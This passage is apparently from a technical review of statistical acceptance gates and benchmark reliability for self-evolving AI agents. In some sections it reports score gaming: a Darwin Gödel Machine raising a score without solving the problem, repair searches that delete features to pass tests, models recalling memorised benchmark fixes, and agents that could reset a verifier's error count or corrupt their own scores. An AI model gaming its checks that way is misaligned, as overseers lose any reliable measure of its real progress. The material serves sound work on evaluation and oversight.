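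5. The candidate replaces the incumbent if the evidence score reaches $1/\alpha_k$ within a fixed number of tasks. Either way, the gate has used up the allowance.

The evidence score after $n$ tasks is

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1+\lambda X_i),$$

where $X_i$ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on task $i$, and $\lambda$ is the fraction staked. PACE uses this formula with $\lambda = 0.5$ and pass/fail scores. In their own simulation, Wu and colleagues average the evidence over four stakes, since the best one depends on the size of the gain.

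The allowance for test $k$ shrinks as $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of any false acceptance in the run. With $\delta$ at 5%, the evidence score must reach 40 in the first test, 120 in the second and 2,200 in the tenth. At a stake of one half, reaching those thresholds takes 10, 12 and 19 straight wins, respectively.

The proof that the total error stays below $\delta$ takes two lines:

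$$P(\text{any false acceptance}) \;\le\; \sum_{k} P(\text{change } k \text{ is no improvement and passes}) \;\le\; \sum_{k} \alpha_k,$$

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \;=\; \delta\left[\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac13\right)+\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac14\right)+\cdots\right] \;=\; \delta.$$

The first line uses the union bound, under which the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their chances. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that led the agent to the candidate being tested, so the gate draws fresh tasks. The record of used allowances must also be part of the protected verifier, because an agent that could reset the count to one would get the largest allowance every time.

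Wu and colleagues simulated the gate on a small problem with known answers. The "agent" was a program that approximates integrals, and each proposed change made its calculation finer or coarser. Its score was the share of 36 integrals that it computed within a set tolerance. Screening used eight tasks, and they tested each gate in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. The results below are for a tolerance of 0.001.

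| Gate | Runs with any false acceptance | Final score | Paired tasks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test of each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then SGM | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

SGM eliminated the false acceptances but needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone, and the final score rose by less than two points. Testing each candidate at the 5% level, without a limit for the whole run, worked just as well. At a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as SGM with a third of the evaluations.

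A second set of simulations, with invented effects, did show a difference between the two tests. SGM made a false acceptance in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% when each candidate was tested separately at the 5% level. But nearly all the errors SGM avoided were acceptances of changes that had no effect. SGM also rejected more useful changes and ended with lower scores. Its later tests become very demanding. For one modest improvement, the chance of acceptance within 512 observations was 29% at the 5% level but under 5% at the level of the tenth test.

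The researchers also used the gate while training an image classifier. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses on 25,000 images, and the gate accepted it. The next candidate, trained from the first, gained 0.4 points on the development images, but it had 401 wins and 405 losses on the test images, so the gate rejected it.

### How many tasks a test needs

The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the gain and on how often the change alters a task's outcome. Let $\Delta$ be the true gain and $q$ the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results. Hu and Tang give the variance of the difference on one task as $q-\Delta^2$. This is because the squared difference is 1 when the results differ and 0 otherwise, so its average is $q$.

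Suppose the gate should accept a worthless candidate at most 5% of the time and a candidate with gain $\Delta$ at least 80% of the time. By the normal approximation, the number of paired tasks it needs is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(q-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The two constants are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to a 5% one-sided error rate and 80% power. For a gain of three percentage points, the formula gives these figures.

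| Tasks whose outcome changes | Wins per 100 tasks | Losses per 100 tasks | Paired tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 1 | about 340 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 3.5 | about 680 |
| 40% | 21.5 | 18.5 | about 2,700 |

All three changes have the same gain, but the last one is hard to confirm because its wins barely outnumber its losses. A local edit therefore takes fewer tasks to confirm than a sweeping replacement with the same gain. At the significance level of SGM's tenth test, the number of tasks needed rises to about 940 for 5% and 7,700 for 40%.

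"Local" here refers to the agent's behaviour. A short edit to a prompt can alter the outcome of a large share of tasks, while a new tool that handles only one supplier's invoices leaves most outcomes unchanged. A sweeping replacement can also be confirmed with few tasks if it is much better. If it changes 40% of outcomes and gains 20 points, the formula gives about 56 tasks. An edit that alters 5% of outcomes can gain at most five points.

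Randomness in the agent means that testing a change takes more runs. Suppose the agent solves each task in a fifth of the test set only half the time. Two runs of the unchanged agent will then disagree on 10% of all tasks. Even a small edit will therefore usually need a test closer to the second row of the table than to the first.

It can help to examine only the tasks that a change could affect. In the first row, the two versions have different outcomes on about 17 of the 340 tasks, and the other tasks don't help show which version is better. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a system called TinyAstral that runs both versions on about 1,150 combinations of task and random seed, fixed in advance. It measures the gain on the combinations that the edit targets or activates. It accepts the edit only if a cautious lower estimate of that gain is positive and the edit produces more wins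 than losses on the failing tasks that prompted it.

Running programming agents on this many tasks can be too expensive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that price, running both the old and new versions of an agent would cost about $4,000 for 340 tasks and over $31,000 for 2,700. SWE-bench Verified also has only 500 tasks, too few for the larger test.

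### The two-gate rule and its ceiling

In September 2026, Cai and colleagues proposed a gate that treats failed and solved tasks separately. Their two-gate rule accepts a candidate if it gains enough on tasks that the incumbent failed and changes little on tasks that the incumbent solved. The required gain, measured as a contribution to the overall score, has to cover the worst case:

$$\text{required gain} \;>\; (1-Z)\,d + e.$$

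Here $Z$ is the incumbent's failure rate, $d$ is the largest average change allowed on solved tasks, and $e$ is the total estimation error. The rule assumes the candidate loses the full $d$ on the solved tasks, regardless of the test result.

The rule therefore stops working once the agent is good enough. An agent with an average score of $J$ has only $1-J$ left to gain, so the rule can approve a change only if

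$$J < 1-(1-Z)\,d-e.$$

With pass/fail scores, $1-Z$ equals $J$, and the condition becomes $J < (1-e)/(1+d)$. If $d$ and $e$ are both 0.05, $J$ must be below $0.95/1.05 \approx 0.905$.

The invoice tool gets 90% of invoices right, just below that ceiling. An edit would have to repair more than 95 of the 100 failures, because the rule subtracts 45 from the number of repairs for possible losses among the 900 successes and another 50 for estimation error. If the tool were already right 91% of the time, the rule would reject even an edit that repaired every failure and broke nothing. More test data would reduce the estimation error, but with $d$ at 0.05 the ceiling could not rise above 95.2%.

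Cai and colleagues offer an alternative, the measured-margin rule, which subtracts the losses that the candidate actually shows:

$$\text{margin} = \text{measured gain on failed tasks} - (1-Z)\times\text{measured loss on solved tasks} - \text{estimation error}.$$

The measured-margin rule accepts the candidate if this margin is positive and the measured loss is within a set limit. Suppose an edit repairs 80 of the 100 failed invoices and breaks none of the others. The two-gate rule rejects it, but the measured-margin rule accepts it if the estimation error is below eight points. The ceiling therefore comes from how the two-gate rule accounts for losses, and a better agent may still be possible. As the agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains shrink, so the estimates must become more precise.

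An experiment on data-science programming tasks showed that a cautious gate can reject many good changes. Cai and colleagues generated 288 changes to an agent's harness and checked each against two conditions, a minimum gain on failed tasks and a maximum change on solved ones. In a separate set of repeated runs, between 26% and 39% of the changes met both conditions, depending on how the agent had generated them. But the gate had only 48 validation tasks for each decision, and it approved only two of the 288 changes. One rejected change had an estimated gain of 14.6 points on those tasks, but its lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5. Further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the tasks in the separate set.

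### Reusing the same test tasks

SGM assumes a supply of fresh tasks, but labelled tasks are often scarce. Sun and colleagues designed a gate called REUSE that uses one test set for the whole run. The agent sees only which candidate the gate accepted, if any, and never sees the scores. It can therefore learn about the test set only from the sequence of decisions, and the number of possible sequences is limited.

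Suppose each round produces eight candidates and the gate has accepted two changes in the first nine rounds. There are 36 ways to choose the two rounds and $8^2 = 64$ ways to choose the two candidates, which makes 2,304 possible histories. REUSE divides its error allowance among all of them, so the guarantee holds whichever history occurs. This makes the thresholds very strict, but the same test set can be reused without invalidating the guarantee.

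Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a language model that tuned an ordinary classification program over 200 rounds. With 2,000 test examples, a simple gate that always took the best-scoring candidate accepted roughly 390 changes in 30 runs, and 75 of these were false acceptances. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, none of them false. The final improvement was nearly the same, at 7.04 points with the simple gate and 7.02 with REUSE, because the simple gate also accepted enough real improvements to make up for the false acceptances.

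Hu and Tang likewise found that the stricter gates they tried did not improve final accuracy. With 16 reused items, a gate calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points below the simple gate (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1). Choosing a candidate on half the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below the simple gate. On one task, using a conventional paired test lost 7 to 12 points of improvement.

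One possible reason is that a lucky score makes the incumbent harder to replace. If the score is ten points too high, a new candidate has to beat that inflated score, so the simple gate becomes stricter. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that reusing the test set can control false upgrades in this way. The proof assumes that the choice of candidates did not depend on the test set, and an agent that studies its failures on those tasks breaks that assumption.

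Even if the simple gate reaches a good final version, its own score is a poor measure of progress. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and latest versions on tasks not used for selection. In their runs, scoring on 64 such tasks removed the average bias at about a tenth of the cost of the search, though a single estimate was still off by about six points.

### Limiting the false share

A gate that allows a few false acceptances can accept more real improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, November 2026) describes such a gate, called TRUST, which limits the share of accepted changes that are false acceptances instead of the chance of any false acceptance.

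TRUST uses a betting test, but its threshold can fall during a run. In the main experiment of 30 rounds, dividing the error budget equally gives a threshold of 100 before the first acceptance, 50 after one and 20 after four. The threshold can fall because one mistake is a smaller share of five accepted changes than of one. A language model can shift more of the budget to promising candidates. If it judges them badly, TRUST may miss improvements, but the limit on the share of mistakes among accepted changes still holds.

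TRUST also allows a small loss. It tests whether the candidate is less than ten points worse than the incumbent, a margin the researchers chose. A further correction makes the test stricter when the gate reuses validation tasks.

The experiment used two models on question answering, reading comprehension and programming, with five runs of each combination of model and task. The table averages the results over the six combinations. It counts an accepted change as false if it brought no improvement, even if its loss was within the tolerance.

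| Gate | False share | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 45.59% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 points |
| SGM, Hoeffding version | 0% | 2.8 points |
| SGM, Bernstein version | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 points |

TRUST had a higher final gain than PACE and both SGM gates in all six combinations. Its lead over the simple gate is much less certain, because the simple gate did better in two of the six. TRUST was more stable than the simple gate, with its largest fall from an earlier peak averaging 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 points for the simple gate.

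The two SGM gates accepted a total of three changes across all runs. They used fixed mathematical bounds, which need a lot of data, instead of the betting score. Under the Hoeffding bound that Wu and colleagues give, a test of 200 paired tasks at the 2.5% level passes only if the measured gain exceeds 19 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well SGM would do with its betting score.

TRUST's formal guarantee is also much weaker than its results. With the experiment's settings, the guarantee is only that changes that lose ten points or more will make up at most 30% of accepted changes on average. The agents started from a low level and gained between 12 and 35 points, so many candidates were clearly better. For a mature agent that improves by one point at a time, a ten-point tolerance could allow changes that do serious damage. The guarantee also assumes a limit on the bias from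 reused tasks, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for finding the right value from data.

### A gate that was too slow to run

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, an agent system from JPMorgan Chase with a gate for edits to its harness. The gate runs the harness with and without the edit on the same tasks and computes a lower bound on the gain that stays valid however often the system checks it. It then lowers the bound in case the edit changes the kind of data the agent meets.

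Like SGM, SEA divides a fixed error budget among an unlimited number of tests. Sengupta points out that the allowances from one natural-looking formula add up to 1.69 times the budget, which would invalidate the guarantee. SEA therefore divides by a larger constant.

However, Sengupta left this gate out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run. SEA raised the number of solved tasks from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in a single run of each version. Those gains came from other parts of the system, so they are not evidence that the gate works. Sengupta also leaves open whether the methods stay reliable when combined, because most of the underlying theorems assume data that the agent did not influence.

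### What an average score leaves out

These tests estimate an average, so they can miss rare disasters. Suppose an edit makes the invoice tool erase the ledger once in every thousand invoices. A test on 340 invoices would miss the fault 71% of the time ($0.999^{340} \approx 0.71$), and a test on 2,700 would miss it 7% of the time. Even if the fault did appear, a pass/fail score would count it as one loss, the same as a misread date. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee puts no limit on catastrophic losses. A company could give such events a much larger penalty in the score, but the penalty would only have an effect if one occurred during testing. A rule that blocks the tool from deleting ledger entries would be more reliable.

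The guarantees also apply only to tasks like those in the test. If a new supplier accounts for a fifth of next month's invoices, a test on last month's invoices provides little evidence of how the agent will handle that fifth. Cai and colleagues show how to subtract an allowance for such a shift from the guaranteed gain, but this requires knowing roughly how large the shift will be. Wu and colleagues note that starting a new error budget for each period does not solve the problem, because each test's tasks must still represent those the agent will face.

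Finally, a statistical test does not check whether the score itself is valid. If the score only checks that invoice entries add up, more data will strengthen the statistical case for accepting a candidate that fakes the sums. The same is true if the agent can corrupt the score or if the benchmark's own tests are wrong.

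## How far the tests themselves can be trusted

Tests can pass incorrect code and fail correct code. Adding more test tasks reduces sampling error but doesn't fix either problem. Researchers who built automatic repair tools found incorrect code passing tests years before language models could write useful code.

### Repairs that removed a feature

GenProg, RSRepair and AE were automatic program-repair tools. Each started with faulty code and a test suite in which at least one test failed because of the fault, then tried small changes until it found a version that passed every test. The method is adaptation-driven, and its acceptance gate consists entirely of tests. GenProg was reported to have repaired 55 of 105 faults.

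*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches behind such results. Some test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error and ignored its output. For 37 of the 55 faults for which GenProg had produced patches, no patch gave the right output even on the tests' own inputs. The researchers then checked whether the remaining patches were correct, and had a test that exposed the mistake in each incorrect one.

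| System | Faults reported as repaired | Faults with a patch that really passed the tests | Faults with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of the passing patches, including 104 of GenProg's 110, just deleted functionality. For example, if a program crashes while exporting a file, deleting the export stops the crash, and every test will pass if none checks the exported file. Some patches also opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove or skip code, and it did at least as well as the other three.

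Researchers call this problem patch overfitting, meaning that a patch passes the tests but doesn't correct the program's behaviour in general. An automatic search has only the tests to go by. The same tests may serve human programmers well, because a person who knows what the export is for is unlikely to delete it to make a test pass.

Better tests kept GenProg from accepting bad patches but did not help it find good ones. When the researchers reran it on the faults it had patched incorrectly, using corrected scripts and the additional tests, it found no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could express few correct repairs. A later system could express correct repairs for 20 of the 105 faults, and GenProg could express only three of those. Stricter tests can likewise protect a self-evolving agent from bad changes, but the agent still needs a way to generate good ones.

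### Eighty times as many tests

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, was for years a standard test of code written by language models. Half of its problems had seven tests or fewer. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average number per problem from 9.6 to 764 with a method called EvalPlus:

1. ChatGPT reads the problem's reference solution and writes inputs that are likely to cause trouble.
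2. A program makes many variations of these inputs, for example by adding one to a number or removing an item from a list.
3. Preconditions filter out invalid inputs.
4. The reference solution and the model's code both run on every remaining input, and any difference in output counts as a failure.

One problem was to write a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order. The function passed all the original tests but failed on two lists that each contained 6, 8 and 1.

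The tests added to HumanEval lowered the pass rates of 26 models by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. They also changed the ranking, as two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests outperformed it on the expanded set. For an acceptance gate, a wrong ranking matters more than inflated scores, because the gate only has to decide which of two versions is better. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions also contained errors.

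The choice of tests mattered more than their number. A reduced set averaging 16 tests per problem was almost as effective as the full one. To choose them, Liu and colleagues looked for tests that together ran every branch of the reference solution, caught small bugs planted in it (a technique called mutation testing), and caught the wrong answers of other models.

EvalPlus requires a reference solution. An agent that edits or replaces a tool can use the old version in much the same way, for example by running the old and new invoice readers on thousands of altered invoices and examining every difference.

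### Correct code that fails

OpenAI and a team of software engineers created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair problems from an earlier benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the final set contains 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

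The audit covered 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

- In 49, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions.
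- In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description did not request. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems are sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that now labels the benchmark "Flawed", previously estimated a lower error rate of 5–10%.

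OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for at least some problems.

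These two faults make each other worse. A narrow test can fail a model that derives a valid solution from the description and pass one that has memorized the original fix, so the score partly measures memorization.

### Code that passes but is not good enough to merge

OpenAI's audit looked for unfair tests among problems that a model often failed, so it provides little information about wrong code that passes. To study that kind of error, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a software project) to review patches from five models. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 296 patches, of which 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

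The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed the models' results relative to that rate. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged about half of the models' patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style and others for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code.

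The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, whereas a human programmer usually can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

METR found little sign of the opposite error, where tests reject valid patches. This happened in only one of the 27 problems for which maintainers reviewed a failed patch. The result is consistent with OpenAI's audit. With only 27 problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI had selected unusually difficult problems. Also, a patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong.

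Newer benchmarks try to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would insist on before merging it. These requirements can cover correctness, damage to existing features and changes to unrelated files. Solutions that meet them all receive a score that also reflects quality.

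In FrontierCode, each task's author looks for tests that are too lenient by trying to pass them with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and for tests that are too strict by writing a valid solution unlike the reference. On some tasks, a language model also adjusts the tests to the names and wording a solution uses, so a solution could still pass if it called a function something other than "get_annotation".

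Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on other benchmarks, but they describe the figure in one place as the reduction in wrong solutions accepted, compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another as the reduction in all misclassifications, compared with leading benchmarks. They work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Outsiders can't easily check the claim because Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private to prevent models from training on them.

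The standard for "correct" is partly a matter of choice. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text, but the solution failed. If a programmer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. There is good reason for a self-evolving agent's gate to check for such faults, because the agent will build on its own code in later rounds.

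Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, introduced stricter standards and larger tasks. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
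| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last, and Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Argon grew from about 7 points to 19. As with HumanEval, a tougher test changed the order as well as the scores. Because Cognition changed the tasks and the standards together, the table doesn't show which caused the drop.

### How test errors affect an evolving agent

The two errors can be combined in one formula. Let $a$ be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, $r$ the chance that the tests reject a right solution, and $f$ the chance that they accept a wrong one. The expected score is then

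$$\text{score} = a(1-r) + (1-a)f.$$

If a change to the agent does not affect $r$ or $f$, the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by $1-r-f$. With $r$ at 10% and $f$ at 20%, a real gain of ten points is measured as seven. The gate needs more tasks to detect the gain, but the score still moves in the right direction.

A search can also change $f$, the share of wrong solutions that pass. Suppose the incumbent solves 60% of tasks and 10% of its wrong solutions pass, while a candidate solves only 55% but 40% of its wrong solutions pass. If the tests never reject a right solution, the measured score rises from 64% to 73%. The gate therefore accepts a worse agent, and the next round starts from it. GenProg's deletions were an extreme case, because the search found exactly the behaviour the tests did not cover.

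When tests reject correct solutions, the gate discards useful changes and the agent spends time diagnosing faults it doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified for the Darwin Gödel Machine to avoid spending computing time on unsolvable tasks. They described all its tasks as solvable, which OpenAI's audit makes doubtful. When an unfair test caused a failure, the diagnosing model may have been looking for a weakness the agent didn't have. A search can also raise its score without solving more problems by lowering $r$, for example by learning which function names the tests expect.

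These errors probably affect new and edited parts to different degrees. A tool for a new job starts with few tests, so its mistakes can easily go undetected, as apparently happened in EvolveTool-Bench. A replacement for an old tool faces many tests, but people may have written them around details of the old version, so the replacement may fail for doing the same job differently. An edit is less likely to fail this way because it usually keeps those details.

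### Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

Tests become even less reliable if an agent can influence its own score. Sakana AI reports that a Darwin Gödel Machine raised a score in one run without solving the underlying problem. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that corrupted benchmarks can leave flaws in evolved agents, and that these flaws often persist after the agents evolve further on clean benchmarks.

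Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, explain why such problems are harder to contain when an agent changes itself. An ordinary agent's weights and tools stay the same, so its defences can rely on them. If every component can change, including the checking code, the defences have nothing fixed to rely on.

The usual remedy is a protected verifier with hidden tests, so the agent can't write code to suit their particular inputs. Another shortcut is to take solutions from the internet. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that a run on that benchmark scores zero if the agent makes unfair use of internet sources that contain solutions.

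Hiding tests from an agent makes faulty ones harder to pass. If a test requires a function called "get_annotation", an agent that can't read the test has to guess or remember that name. People must therefore check even more carefully for narrow tests when the tests are hidden.

The larger drawback is that a protected verifier can't improve with the agent. A weak agent's failures on simple tests may be informative, but a stronger agent will pass them all, and the scores will no longer show which changes help. The verifier also keeps its original mistakes. If an agent's changes had always been checked only against HumanEval's first tests, the function that lost its sorted order would have passed in every round.

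Letting an agent improve its own verifier would bring back the risk that its score rises because the tests became more lenient rather than because the agent got better. Li and colleagues' Lean agent was given harder theorems over time while the proof checker stayed the same, which avoided much of this problem. This works because a single checker can verify proofs of any theorem. Ordinary programming tasks have no universal checker, so each new task needs its own tests.

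For those tasks, people can revise the verifier between rounds of evolution. They then need to run the incumbent and the candidate again on the new tests, because scores from different versions are not comparable. Between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, the scores of the six models in the table fell by 9 to 26 points, although the models had not changed. Revision also takes a lot of work. OpenAI needed several large rounds of human review to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified, even though experts had already screened every problem once.

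### Tests that the agent writes itself

An agent can write extra tests to guide its work while a protected verifier makes the final judgement. Sengupta built this into SEA, whose statistical gate was too slow for the main coding experiments. A model reads a bug's description, and sometimes the source code, and writes short programs that check for the correct behaviour. This is often easier than fixing the bug, because the description usually includes what goes wrong.

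SEA keeps a test only if it fails on the unrepaired code. A test that already passes there can't show whether a repair worked. SEA also discards tests with syntax errors, and another model checks that the failure matches the symptom in the bug report. With $A$ for the set of tests that remain, a repair scores

$$V = \frac{\text{number of tests in } A \text{ that pass after the repair}}{\text{number of tests in } A}.$$

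SEA can also set the score to zero if the repair breaks a check that passed before. The agent uses this score to revise its repair. The benchmark's own tests run only once, on the finished version, so their results cannot influence the search.

With self-written tests as the only addition, the agent solved 32 of 52 SWE-bench Verified problems, and the control solved 29. Each figure comes from a single run, and the difference could easily be chance. In another run, the agent had a different mechanism instead, which accepted no changes. That agent was effectively the same as the control, but it solved 36. The logs give somewhat better evidence of what the tests did. In the full system, which included self-written tests, the agent ran tests about 50% more often than the control, so it spent more effort checking and revising its repairs.

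Sengupta acknowledges in the paper's limitations section that self-written tests can produce false passes. This contradicts the paper's claim that a bad test can cause SEA to undervalue a correct repair but never to accept a wrong one. A test that fails on the old code can detect some difference, but it may not require the right behaviour. Suppose the invoice tool crashes on a new format, and the agent writes a test that requires only a non-empty result. The test fails before the repair and passes afterwards, even if every amount is wrong. A test that expects the wrong total is worse, because only a wrong reading of the invoice can pass it.

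GenProg's test suites also contained at least one test that failed on the unrepaired code, but its patches still deleted features. A test suite therefore needs both tests that expose the fault and regression tests, such as the 900 confirmed readings for the invoice tool.

The admission rule filters out almost no tests for newly built components. If a tool does not yet exist, any test that calls it will fail on the old code, whatever the test requires. Mutation testing is stricter. The verifier could plant small bugs in the new tool, such as skipping the last line item or swapping the day and month, and keep only the tests that catch at least one of them. This would remove the test for a non-empty result, but it could not show that the expected totals are right. To check the totals, the agent still needs an independent source of correct answers, such as the five invoices that staff labelled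 by hand.

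## Self-changing agents and AI-rewritten software in use

Some companies now use agents that build their own tools, and engineers have used AI agents to rewrite large programs that many people depend on. Most accounts of this work come from the people who did it, so these accounts deserve some caution. But they cover conditions that benchmarks usually leave out, such as live data that changes without notice.

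### Amazon's tools for warehouse alarms

An Amazon agent responds to alarms on the loading dock of a fulfilment centre. It follows a written decision tree with 44 questions about the state of the dock and 19 possible actions, from rerouting packages to shutting down a robot.

In the original design, a sub-agent answered each question by writing new code to query the centre's data. Most of that code was much the same from one alarm to the next, and a complex alarm could take over 100 model calls. Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, describe a system that writes the code for each question once and saves it as a tool:

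1. The sub-agent answers the question for three past cases. The system records its code, the data it received and whether its answers were right.
2. A tool-making model reads this record and the written procedure, then writes a tool that returns "true", "false" or "no data".
3. The system runs the tool on between 100 and 200 labelled training cases.
4. If the tool gets any of them wrong, the model diagnoses the failures and rewrites the tool, up to three times.
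5. The system keeps the version that passes the most training cases.

If a tool crashes or is missing, the agent goes back to writing code for that question and uses tools for the rest. The researchers trained the agent partly on runs with missing tools so it would keep this ability.

They also measured how often the process produced a tool that was right on every held-out case for its question. The table gives the results for GLM-4.7, the model they chose for production.

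| What the tool-making model had | Tools with no errors on held-out cases |
|---|---|
| The written procedure | 75.7% |
| The procedure and the record of real queries | 84.9% |
| The procedure and the repair rounds | 89.3% |
| All three | 94.5% |

In the library now in use, 42 of the 44 tools passed every held-out case, a far better record than that of the self-written tools and skills in benchmarks. Amazon's tool-making model had real data, known answers and a fixed format for every tool, and each tool had to answer only one narrow question.

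The known answers came from another program, which the researchers wrote by coding experts' explanations of how to answer each question. That program ran on historical records but could not run on the live systems, so the tool-making model's job was close to reproducing an existing program in a new setting.

Fewer labels would have been enough to write most of the tools. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool-making model and only five labelled cases per question, 91.8% of tools still passed every held-out case. But five cases provide little evidence of whether a particular tool is correct, so the large held-out sets were still needed to find the wrong ones.

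### Speed, accuracy and gaps in the procedure

The tools reduced the agent's median response time in production by 42%. Because the tools return such short answers, the main agent can also call them directly, without a sub-agent. In a controlled offline test with a different model, calling them directly reduced the median response time by a further 62%.

On 1,500 past alarms, the tools lowered the error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another, or about 15 fewer errors in each case. Without the tools, the sub-agent sometimes checked a similar but wrong measurement, or found the right answer and reported it incorrectly. The tools have since handled over 5,000 live alarms, but the published accuracy figures cover only the 1,500 past alarms.

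Almost all the remaining failures in tool-making came from four of the 44 questions. For three of them, neither the procedure nor the training cases covered certain unusual data, such as missing values. In a trial with Claude Opus 4.6, adding labelled cases raised the success rate from 94.5% to 96.6%, and also clarifying the procedure raised it to 99.9%.

On the fourth question, the repair rounds made a tool worse. Before reducing staff, the agent must use a five-minute average to check that a conveyor belt is empty enough. The first version of the tool was almost right but left out readings from the exact start of the period, so it failed six training cases. A later version averaged over ten minutes and failed fewer cases, but it no longer followed the procedure, much as GenProg's patches passed tests by removing features.

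### Faults that appeared in live data

A saved tool always gives the same answer to the same input, so a sudden change in its answers points to a change in the data. A monitoring agent reads the tools' logs for such signs. Using the tools exposed three problems in the systems that supply the data:

- One field had a different data type in the test and live systems. Freshly written code had adapted without anyone noticing, but the tool failed in the same way every time, which made the cause easy to find.
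- One data source counted all past events, while the procedure referred only to current ones. The tool had passed its offline tests, but in production it answered "true" suspiciously often.
- One source switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75.

The last problem also shows a weakness of saved tools. Freshly written code might have adapted to decimals, but a saved tool that compares 0.75 with a threshold meant for percentages will keep giving wrong answers until someone repairs it.

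To correct a tool, the team reruns the tool-making process. The new version must pass the held-out cases and a manual review. Before a new version of the whole agent goes live, it runs "in shadow", processing live alarms alongside the current agent without acting on them. People review the cases where the two disagree. The team can restore an old tool by changing a setting, though Kujanpää and colleagues report that they have not yet needed to.

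### MOSS and the limits of rollback

At Amazon, people decide which questions need a tool, and the system writes the code. MOSS can change much more, because it edits the source code of the agent's harness. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOSS* that better prompts and skills cannot fix some faults, such as messages that go to the wrong channel, because ordinary code controls that behavior. They built MOSS for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat apps.

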